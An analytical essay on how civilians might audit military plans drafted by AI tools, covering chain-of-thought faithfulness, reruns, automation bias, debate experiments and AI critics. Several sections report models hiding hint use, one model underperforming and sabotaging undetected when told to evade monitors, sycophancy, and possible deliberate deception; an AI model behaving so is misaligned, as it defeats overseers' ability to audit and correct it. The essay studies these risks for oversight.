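In July 2026, the Army was still testing COA-GPT, a tool that generates and compares courses of action. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Army Research Laboratory took it to Project Convergence, a large Army exercise at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July. The laboratory says the tool could cut planning time from days or hours to seconds, but its announcement gives no figures on the quality of the plans.

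Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. DefenseScoop (2025) reported when the project began in March 2025 that it would draft operation plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks. The first users were to be the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. An Indo-Pacific Command official told Defense One (2025) that the command was about to use it in the second half of an exercise called Pacific Sentry.

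In January 2026, Scale AI, the main contractor, was still describing some of Thunderforge's functions in the future tense. It wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) that agents "will be designed" to test plans in thousands of simulations overnight. By the autumn, Scale AI had an advertisement titled *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the same promotion, attributes the 36% figure to independent tests of mission analysis, in which quality was at least equal to that of control groups. It does not name the testers, so outsiders cannot check what they counted as quality.

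The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk. It continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds. The official announcement, the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that the system does not select or strike targets by itself and that it will be rigorously tested throughout its development and use, but includes no test results. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026), a defence intelligence security official outside the programme said that many offices were building their own agents and that tracking the performance of every one was a major challenge.

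Officers also have general-purpose AI tools. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil to its internal AI platform for work that includes planning and logistics, according to War on the Rocks. A staff could therefore have a language model draft a plan without using a specialised planning tool.

### The faults and who caught them

The reported faults differ in what a reviewer needs in order to notice them:

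| Fault | Reported example | Who caught it | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical condition left out | An infrared weapon chosen for cloudy weather | People assessing DASH-2 | Knowledge of the weapon |
| Limits on resources left out | The first plan in the Pacific wargame | The players, after 30 minutes | A list of what is available and what the plan uses |
| Wrong travel times | Errors of 30 to 60 minutes at Fort Polk | Heads of staff sections | A map and realistic speeds |
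| Wrong or invented details | Unit names, phase lines and control measures at Fort Polk | Heads of staff sections | The original order and the planners' notes |
| A major issue left out | Taiwan, in a crisis with China | The lead facilitator | Knowledge of the region |

None of these accounts describes a trial with reviewers who lacked military training. Civilians could probably find the invented names by comparing documents, and the missing resources if they had the figures, but they would be much less likely to notice the infrared weapon. The list is also incomplete, and no reviewer can correct that, because it contains only the faults that somebody caught.

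Checking for wrong numbers or false names would not have revealed the omission of Taiwan. The facilitator knew to look for it because she or he had seen students leave Taiwan out of their proposals ever since it faded from the news.

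## Do the techniques still work when an AI system wrote the plan?

When a plan omits something as important as Taiwan, reviewers can ask the officers who wrote it why. If an AI planning tool wrote the plan, reviewers can question the tool freely, but its answers may not reflect how it produced the plan. This weakens any technique that relies on the author's explanation. Techniques that check the plan for internal contradictions or against outside facts work much as before. Reviewers can also have the tool rewrite the whole plan in minutes with one assumption changed, a test that few human staffs would have time for.

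### Interviews and documents

Dewar and colleagues thought a reviewer should ideally have access to both a plan's documents and the people who wrote them. An officer who helped plan an evacuation can describe what he saw at the airfield, which options he dropped and what the colonel said about ferries. A language model has no site visit to recall, and unless someone saved the session, it has no record of drafting the plan. If a reviewer asks about the evacuation a week later, the model generates a new explanation from the text in front of it, as an outside reader would. The best substitute for the planners' memory is a record of what people contributed: the prompt, the attached documents, the drafts they rejected and the changes they made by hand.

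Textual clues to hidden assumptions are also less informative when an AI system wrote the plan. When an officer writes "experience has shown that the neighbouring state opens its airspace", somebody presumably had that experience, and a reviewer can ask when. An AI system may use the phrase only because plans and manuals often contain it. Similarly, the interpreters sent to the land border might have revealed an officer's private doubt about the runway, but in an AI system's draft they could be left over from some other evacuation. Both clues are still worth asking about.

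Argument mapping and the British assumptions review lose almost nothing, because they need only the text and some evidence to compare it with.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and a reviewer might treat it as the planner's working notes. It can serve that purpose only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets out what faithfulness requires. Suppose the tool writes that the neighbour has opened its airspace before, that an airlift would be fastest, and that it therefore recommends an airlift:

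- Each step must matter. If someone changes "has opened" to "has never opened" and the recommendation stays the same, the step was trivial.
- The conclusion must depend on the reasoning. It does not if the tool would have recommended an airlift whatever it had written beforehand.
- The reasoning must be complete. It is not if a remark in the guidance about the general's liking for aircraft tipped the result and the reasoning never mentions it.

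To test completeness, researchers plant a hint in a question, such as a suggested answer. If the model's answer changes to match, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length. These models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20 per cent of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that some models have written "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one.

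*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, reports that they often invent a derivation for an answer that researchers have supplied. They can also correct a mistake internally without correcting it in the written reasoning, so a reviewer could spend time on an arithmetic error that didn't affect the plan.

Other findings are more favourable. Reasoning models are more faithful than models without that training, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. But it also cites research on "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. For the evacuation, the written working behind the timetable might therefore be more trustworthy than the stated reasons for choosing aircraft over ferries. A tool probably has to work through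 a timetable, but it could choose aircraft at once and justify the choice afterwards.

The 20 per cent figure may not hold for military plans. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. One of the more encouraging comparisons it describes used only a multiple-choice test and hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

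The newest evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's "monitorability" is lower than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone reading Astra's chain of thought is less likely to detect misbehaviour. Gizmodo quotes the company's fuller safety document as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

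These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. The company saw no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning steps at all. An audit procedure that depends on reading a tool's reasoning could therefore stop working when the supplier changes the model.

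Reviewers can still search the chain of thought for assumptions. If it contains "assuming the airspace is open", they can test that assumption, even if that step did not influence the plan. But they cannot conclude that the chain of thought lists every assumption the plan makes.

### What remains of the premortem and the red team

A premortem is partly meant to make criticism safe. An AI system has no career to protect, so only the instruction to imagine failure still applies. A reviewer can tell the system that it is the eleventh day and 2,000 people are still in the city, then ask it to explain why.

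That instruction may help, because language models tend to agree with their users. *Opening the Black Box* reports that they frequently accept a user's false premise even when they have the correct information, and then generate a plausible justification. An officer who asks the tool to confirm that a plan is sound will probably be told that it is. But the same tendency means that the tool will list causes of failure as readily for a good plan as for a bad one, so the length of the list says little about the plan's quality.

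A premortem on a machine's plan may also draw less out of the staff, because they may know less about the plan. Officers who build a timetable themselves might learn that loading went badly in the last exercise and keep quiet about it, but they may never find out if they receive a finished timetable from software.

The human staff can still have reasons to stay silent. An officer who recommended the tool's plan to the commander has staked his reputation on it, and a captain may hesitate to attack a plan that the colonel has praised, even if a tool wrote it. The staff should therefore hold its own premortem, with everyone writing alone before anyone sees the tool's list.

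A red team will find an AI system easier to deal with than the planners at Central Command, because it will revise a plan as soon as someone asks. But if a reviewer wrongly insists that the runway is too short, the system may simply reassign all 6,000 people to the ferries. A human planner would probably argue, and the argument could show who was right.

If a British-style premortem traces a failure to the decision to send one crew per aircraft, the staff can still change that decision, but perhaps nobody can explain why the AI system included it in the plan.

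### Negating one assumption and running the tool again

A reviewer with an AI planning tool can reverse an assumption in the prompt and have the tool write the plan again, instead of only imagining the opposite. For example, they can replace "the neighbouring state will open its airspace" with "the neighbouring state has refused access" and leave the rest of the prompt alone. The result is also a first draft of a plan for when the assumption fails, and writing that plan took the most work in RAND's method.

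The closest published research concerns everyday uses of language models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model and investigates the cause. The system collects 30 answers to each prompt. When it finds something odd, it edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour recurs.

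In one case, a model called Gemma-3-27B explained a short computer program and, in 26 of 30 answers, misstated the range of numbers a function could return. The system then renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", and the error fell to one answer in 30. The old names had apparently caused the error. A complete investigation of this kind cost roughly $1 to $2.

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured changes rather than the system's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They tested three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity, and none improved predictions of how an edit would change its behaviour. They point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. A reviewer should do the same before spending much time asking a planning tool for its reasons.

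One rerun is not enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the tool includes chartered ferries in 40 per cent of its evacuation plans, regardless of what the prompt says about the airspace. If p is this share, the chance that one plan written before the edit and one written after it will differ on the ferries is:

2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

A reviewer who compares only two plans would therefore see a difference almost half the time, even though the edit has no effect. With n plans for each version of the prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two shares is √(2p(1 − p)/n). For 30 plans each, the standard error is about 0.13, so chance alone will usually produce a difference under 25 percentage points. If ferries appear in four of 30 plans with the airspace open and in 27 of 30 with it closed, the difference is 77 points,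 and the edit almost certainly caused most of it.

Small changes in wording can also affect the plan. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) gives examples of models whose advice varied after changes to the prompt. The models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so newer ones may be more consistent. To check a tool's consistency, the reviewer can reword the original assumption without changing its meaning, run the tool another 30 times and see how much the plans vary.

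These runs show what the tool's output is sensitive to. They cannot show whether the neighbour will open its airspace, since nothing in them comes from the neighbour. Nor do they settle whether the evacuation depends on the assumption. If the reviewer changes two trips per aircraft per day to one and the tool still has everyone out by the ninth day, the assumption has not become unimportant. The airlift would then take 17 days, so the tool has made a serious error. The reviewer needs an independent judgement to interpret the result:

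| Result of the rerun | The operation depends on the assumption | The operation does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| The plan changes | The tool has responded to the assumption, and someone should check the new plan | The tool is reacting to wording or an irrelevant detail |
| The plan stays the same | The tool has missed something important | The assumption probably needs little more attention |

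An edit can also change more than the reviewer intended. "The neighbouring state has refused access" suggests hostility, so the tool might keep buses away from the border as well as rerouting the aircraft. "Thunderstorms have closed the neighbour's airspace" would test the loss of airspace without suggesting hostility. Reviewers can also negate only the assumptions they have found, and they need the same version of the tool and the same inputs, which a civilian outside the headquarters may not get.

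### More options than anyone can read

At one minute per response, software could draft responses to all 1,023 combinations of ten possible failures in about 17 hours. But a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each response would need about 170 hours.

*Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that would produce thousands of alternative courses of action for a battalion during a battle. The researchers, at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, use field manuals to estimate how fast units advance and how engagements end. Their software evaluates options while it generates new ones, so earlier results can guide the search for better ones.

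Nobody can read thousands of options, so an auditor would have to examine how the software scores them. If the manual overstates how fast vehicles move through mud, every muddy route will score too high. The options that rely most on those routes may then rank first, so choosing the top option could make the error worse.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Major Vincenzo Gallitelli of the Italian Army uses the Vietnam War to warn about such scores. The Pentagon measured progress by counting enemy dead, and units exaggerated their counts to please superiors. In a later study he cites, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Software won't exaggerate figures to please superiors, but it will optimize for whatever score its developers chose, even if that score is a poor measure.

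Software can also select a small, varied set of plans. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenarios, describes this as a diversity planning problem. The planner looks for at most k plans, each with a cost of at most c, and measures the set's variety with a function λ. It either maximises λ or accepts any set whose λ reaches a chosen threshold. One approach generates many plans, groups similar ones and selects from different groups. Another forbids the behaviour of every plan already found, so the next one has to differ.

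For the evacuation, a commander might set k at four and receive plans for an airlift, a sea route, a road convoy and a mixture of these. But if λ counts departure times, four airlifts leaving at different hours could also score well. The reviewer should ask what λ counts, and prefer a measure based on what the plans rely on, such as routes, ports and allies.

### Options that share an assumption

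Four plans that look different can still share an assumption. This happens with human staffs too, but when one tool writes all four plans, the shared assumption may never have been on anyone's list of assumptions.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models answering open-ended questions converge on the same core ideas in different words, and that answers can overlap word for word even when researchers paraphrase the question. Different models also give overlapping answers, so a second system checking the plan may not provide an independent view.

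The evidence is disputed. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined three of the paper's central results. Their reanalysis contradicted its best-known example, that models' metaphors about time fell into just two clusters. The paper had also compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which is a weak test because any answers to the same question are likely to have something in common. Some similarity remained after the reanalysis, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

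Neither paper tested military plans, but the finding about prompts suggests a simple check. The reviewer makes a table with a row for each option and a column for each thing the options use, such as the runway, the coast road, buses and fuel. Anything that every option uses is a possible shared assumption. If both the airlift and the ferries depend on the coast road, the reviewer can tell the tool to plan without the road. If the tool finds no workable alternative, the commander should ask an experienced planner whether one exists and, if not, how to protect the road.

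This check would not have revealed that every option omitted Taiwan, because a table of what the options use includes only things that at least one of them mentions.

### Deference to polished output

Reviewing a finished plan is a different task for an officer from building one. War on the Rocks warns that as models improve, their output becomes more coherent, and persuasive reasoning can hide a weak assumption. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, would make that assumption even harder to catch.

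*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses the US Army's Patriot missile system as one of its examples. In 2003, Patriot units in the Iraq war misidentified coalition aircraft in two incidents that killed three people. In some of the Patriot errors that year, a human operator had to confirm the engagement and did. Army guidance, repetitive drills and the system's earlier success had all encouraged operators to trust it.

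The opposite error, disregarding a system that is right, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people, although the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft. The Navy had trained its crews to put human judgement ahead of the system. Requiring a person to approve a plan therefore does not ensure that the person will use the software's output well.

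Experiments give some idea of who defers to AI recommendations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After each initial answer, most participants received a recommendation, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong.

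People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. This pattern suggests that a brief introduction to AI could make civilian auditors slightly more deferential than no introduction. Some of the advice was correct, though, so switching was not always a mistake.

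*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier tasks, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for other differences, the estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent. Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, although some participants may have been confident in their own answers.

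The public results date from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, so greater familiarity with AI may explain part of the gap. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". Civilian auditors may resemble the public sample more closely, which is a reason to train them on examples of wrong AI output. The cadets also switched almost twice as often when told the source had been extensively tested. A label such as "97 per cent viable" might have a similar effect on a reviewer.

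Other experiments found too little trust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, adds in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that giving participants more detailed information eliminated the gap. More detail helps if it is accurate, but if a planning tool's account of its reasoning doesn't match how it produced the plan, the detail could lead people to trust the plan more than they should.

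In realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, the Australian Army Research Centre also found that people may not consider the data from an AI system at all. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, but made less effort when the AI was confident.

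That loss of effort may be the greater danger for an audit, because an audit depends on people looking hard for faults. These experiments mostly involved quick decisions about a single aircraft, strike or claim, so they do not show how people treat a 40-page plan. As a precaution, reviewers could write down their own estimates before reading the tool's. Someone who has already worked out that an airlift needs nine days is more likely to notice if the plan allows only seven.

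### If a system misstates its reasons deliberately

An AI system's written reasoning can be unfaithful without any intent to deceive, and all the faults reported in military experiments can be explained without deception. But a system might also misstate its reasons deliberately to pursue a goal its users did not give it. OpenAI's tests show that a current model can conceal things when told to. They do not show that any planning tool does so without being told to, but an audit of an important plan should allow for deliberate deception.

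In that case, questioning the tool further would help little, because every answer would come from the same unreliable source. Reruns would also be less informative, since the system might recognise a test and behave differently. The audit would have to rest on evidence from outside the system, such as a map, the aircraft's published range, the fuel depot's records, a diplomat's report from the neighbouring capital, or a loading estimate from an officer who has not seen the plan. A trial flight with families on board would show how long the search and boarding take, whatever led the tool to assume two trips a day.

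The auditor also has to get this evidence without using the tool. For example, if the same tool summarised the fuel depot's records, somebody needs to telephone the depot.

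## Can a second AI system do the red teaming?

A reviewer who distrusts an AI planning tool's account of its own plan could ask a different AI system to find faults in the plan. The critic had no part in writing the plan and may have information about aircraft or airfields that a civilian lacks. In the evacuation case, a civilian might first ask it to list every claim the airlift relies on, with the sentence or action behind each one, then run a premortem with it, and then ask for the strongest case against flying at all.

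The critic might answer that the runway is too short for a loaded aircraft, that the airlift and the ferries both need buses on the same coast road, and that families will refuse to board without relatives who have no papers. A civilian could have missed all three. But somebody still has to find out which problems are real, and an AI critic's value depends largely on whether a civilian can do that.

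### Military trials

In February 2026, an instructor and two students at the US Army's Command and General Staff College described one trial in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an article in Small Wars Journal. They used a language model comparable to GPT-4.1 to wargame two courses of action. They gave it the operation order, doctrine manuals and handbooks on both sides' capabilities, and told it to act as an impartial adjudicator. In each turn, the staff entered the friendly action, and the model estimated the enemy's reaction and the outcome.

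For the first course of action, the staff used a long prompt that listed every friendly action. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and the officers often had to step in to keep them realistic. For the second, they ran two copies of the model side by side, one with the long prompt and one with a short prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks. They found the short prompt's results far more realistic.

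In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model estimated that the battalion would keep 75 per cent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 per cent. The officers thought this too optimistic and asked why. The model's explanation cited the artillery and aircraft supporting the attack, so they weakened that support and ran the turn again:

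| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The officers realised they had been assuming, without saying so, that the support would make little difference. They concluded that the reruns proved the model's logic sound. The reruns do show that the estimate depended on the supporting fire, as stated in the explanation, but not that a real battalion would keep 75 per cent of its strength, because all four figures came from the same model.

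The trial had no comparison group, and the model was adjudicating a wargame, not criticising the plan's reasoning. The hidden assumption was also discovered only because officers found a number hard to believe. A civilian with no sense of what three companies can do against five would probably have accepted the number. The article recommends AI for red teaming partly because it can model the enemy "without friendly bias", which is hard to reconcile with the results of the first course of action.

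In an earlier trial, students at the Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting used a language model called Hermes to plan how to deter an adversary. A team from Scale AI had loaded it with doctrine, open-source intelligence and research on deterrence (Jensen and Tadross, 2023, *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning*). The students asked about regional economies and enemy methods, such as how a country uses its submarines. Hermes answered questions about doctrine very well, but Jensen and Tadross warn that language models tend to do poorly at distances and counting, and that people must still try to prove the answers wrong. Tadross worked for Scale AI. The article does not compare the students' plans with plans made without Hermes.

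A more recent article, *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, November 2026), proposes using AI to generate opponents that adapt during officers' exercises. Realistic opponents currently require experienced people and long preparation, so schools often use scripted ones, and students may learn how to beat the script. Garinet and Murphy want instructors to stay in charge and schools to keep evaluating whether the AI teaches anything. Their AI would mainly play the enemy rather than review the reasoning in a plan.

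### Early debate experiments

AI researchers have studied a closely related problem called scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise a system that may outperform them at the task. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering difficult questions. The people did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did unaided.

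Other researchers have tested debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about short science-fiction stories that the debaters could read but the judges could not. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Software marked quotations as verified if they matched the text.

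After a debate, human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people with no help. When the judges were language models, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent. Khan and colleagues also tested a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the rest while the judge asked questions. Human judges with this adviser were right 78 per cent of the time. In the tests with model judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

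A civilian who asks one critic for the strongest case against a plan is relying on a single adviser and has told it which side to argue.

### What happened on other tasks

Much of debate's benefit seems to have come from the judge being unable to see the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran debates on nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with language models as judges. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over asking the judge directly. The single adviser did worse than debate, even when it could choose its own side. Judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one.

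Two later studies used human judges and subjects closer to real disputes. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments and collected 507 human judgements across all their experiments. In both studies, debate improved accuracy and a single adviser did not:

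| Study and judges | Debate: before → after | Single adviser: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, people with mainstream beliefs | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Little-known science, people without expertise | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The gains are much smaller than in the 2024 story experiment. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about half of their judges from people who held a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain why the debate group's accuracy began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After the debate, it was only about eight points above that level. Combining the judges' votes, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. An organisation that wants several civilians to assess an AI critic's objections should therefore probably collect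 their verdicts separately.

The same experiments give little support for having a third AI system decide which side is right. Debate made GPT-5.2 a significantly more accurate judge, while Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate, though that drop could have been chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports the experiment most like an audit. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Nothing was hidden from the judge. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

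In the two pairings where the critic made no difference, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. In one of these pairings, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement. A civilian could therefore ask for one critique and spend the remaining time checking it.

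### Why a war plan is a harder case

Every question in these experiments had a known answer, so the researchers could count how often judges were right. Nobody can yet check a judge's verdict that way when a plan claims a neighbour will open its airspace next month. A plan's arithmetic and distances are most like the experimental tasks, but they are also the parts a civilian can most easily check without AI.

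The judges also received one specific dispute, usually with two possible answers. An auditor first has to find the few claims worth disputing in a plan that may contain hundreds.

Quotations also prove less about a plan than about a story. A verified quotation can settle what happened in a story, but a verified quotation from the evacuation plan, such as "the neighbouring state will open its airspace", shows only that the planners wrote it. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates in which debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will eventually help with long-term planning, but did not test this.

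### Shared errors and critics from different developers

An AI critic can add little if it makes the same mistakes as the planning tool. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers.

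Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together. The typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasters' errors have an average correlation of r, they are worth this many independent forecasters:

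N = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. If all three models predict that the neighbour will cooperate, their agreement gives the commander only slightly more information than one model's prediction would.

Using a critic from a different developer, the usual suggestion, probably helps, but less than one might hope. In the 2025 study, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer only about two percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies on one set of questions, and about seven points more often on another. The more accurate two models were, the more errors they shared, even when they came from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026)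 examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated estimates by one model and 0.59 between estimates by different models, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. By the formula, adding a second estimate from the same model gives the equivalent of 1.05 independent estimates, and adding one from a different model gives 1.26.

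When Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss a debate, accuracy rose from 58 to 64 per cent if the panel mixed models from three developers, but did not improve if all seven were copies of one model. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personas, which may explain part of the improvement.

Human reviewers add more variety than extra AI reviewers do. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 scientific papers. Some came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for pairs from different people. Overlap isn't always a fault, since two good reviewers may find the same serious error. But the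 three AI reviewers together raised only 46 per cent of the points that the human reviewers raised. Someone with a budget for three reviews of the evacuation plan would probably learn more from one AI critic and two people than from three AI critics.

### Invented faults and checkable facts

The same study is the best available evidence on false criticisms, because reviewing a plan is more like reviewing a long paper than answering a multiple-choice question. The scientists judged 82 to 86 per cent of the AI reviewers' criticisms correct, compared with 92 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper, but the correct AI criticisms were more often important. About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made, and 82 per cent of these were correct.

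A useful AI critic can therefore still mislead. If 86 per cent of its criticisms are correct and its errors are independent, a list of five has about a 53 per cent chance (1 − 0.86^5) of containing at least one false criticism. Many of the false criticisms arose because the AI reviewers did not know the conventions of a specialised field, lost track of material spread over many files, or exaggerated minor issues. These problems would also matter in a military audit. For example, a critic might call the evacuation plan's single crew per aircraft reckless because it had overlooked an annex that provides relief crews.

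Critics can also miss faults. In the coding and logic experiments, the critics erred mostly by approving wrong solutions rather than by inventing objections. A civilian should not take a short list of criticisms as a sign that the plan is sound.

One remedy is to require every criticism to cite a fact that someone can check. If the critic writes that the runway is too short, it must give the runway's length, the distance a loaded aircraft needs and a source for each. The civilian can then check both figures without relying on the critic. If the critic writes that the airlift and the ferries share a road, it must cite the pages that describe the two routes, so that the civilian can trace them on a map. An objection with no such fact may still be right, so it can go on a separate list of questions for an expert.

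Requiring an AI reviewer to cite sources does not guarantee that its criticisms are correct. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues required the AI reviewers to support each criticism with quotations, 14 to 18 per cent of the criticisms were still wrong. Somebody has to open the source and check whether it supports the criticism.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers a way to reason about what such checks can guarantee. A person accepts a model's claim only after it passes checks, and the guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these rates were 10 and 5 per cent, at most 15 per cent of false criticisms would survive one check, and about 2 per cent would survive two independent checks. Looking up the runway's length on two websites that copied it from the same outdated chart would count as only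 one check.

Checking claims against evidence works best for claims about distances, quantities and documents. A dated news report can prove that a neighbouring country closed its airspace during an earlier war, but not that it will do so again.

### When the reviewer cannot judge the critique

A civilian who cannot tell whether crews can make two trips a day may also be unable to judge a critic's claim that they can't. The experiments with single advisers support this objection, because judges often believed a confident adviser that was wrong.

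The conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified are also hard to meet together. The critic has to be better than the reviewer at spotting errors, and the reviewer has to check the critic's claims. An AI critic has most to offer on subjects civilians know least about, such as loading times, but those are also the subjects where they are least able to check its claims. Civilians can easily confirm that two routes share a road, but they might have noticed that without help. An AI critic is probably most useful to them for finding faults that are hard to spot but easy to confirm once pointed out, such as an annex that contradicts the main plan.

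An organisation can measure some of this by giving the critic an old plan with planted faults. The same test would show how reliable civilian auditors are. Suppose officers plant 20 faults and the critic makes 40 criticisms, 12 of which identify planted faults. Experts examine the other 28 and find that 21 describe real problems and seven are false. The critic has found 60 per cent of the planted faults, and about 83 per cent of its criticisms are correct. With only 20 faults, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 39 to 78 per cent, so the organisation would need to test the critic on several plans.

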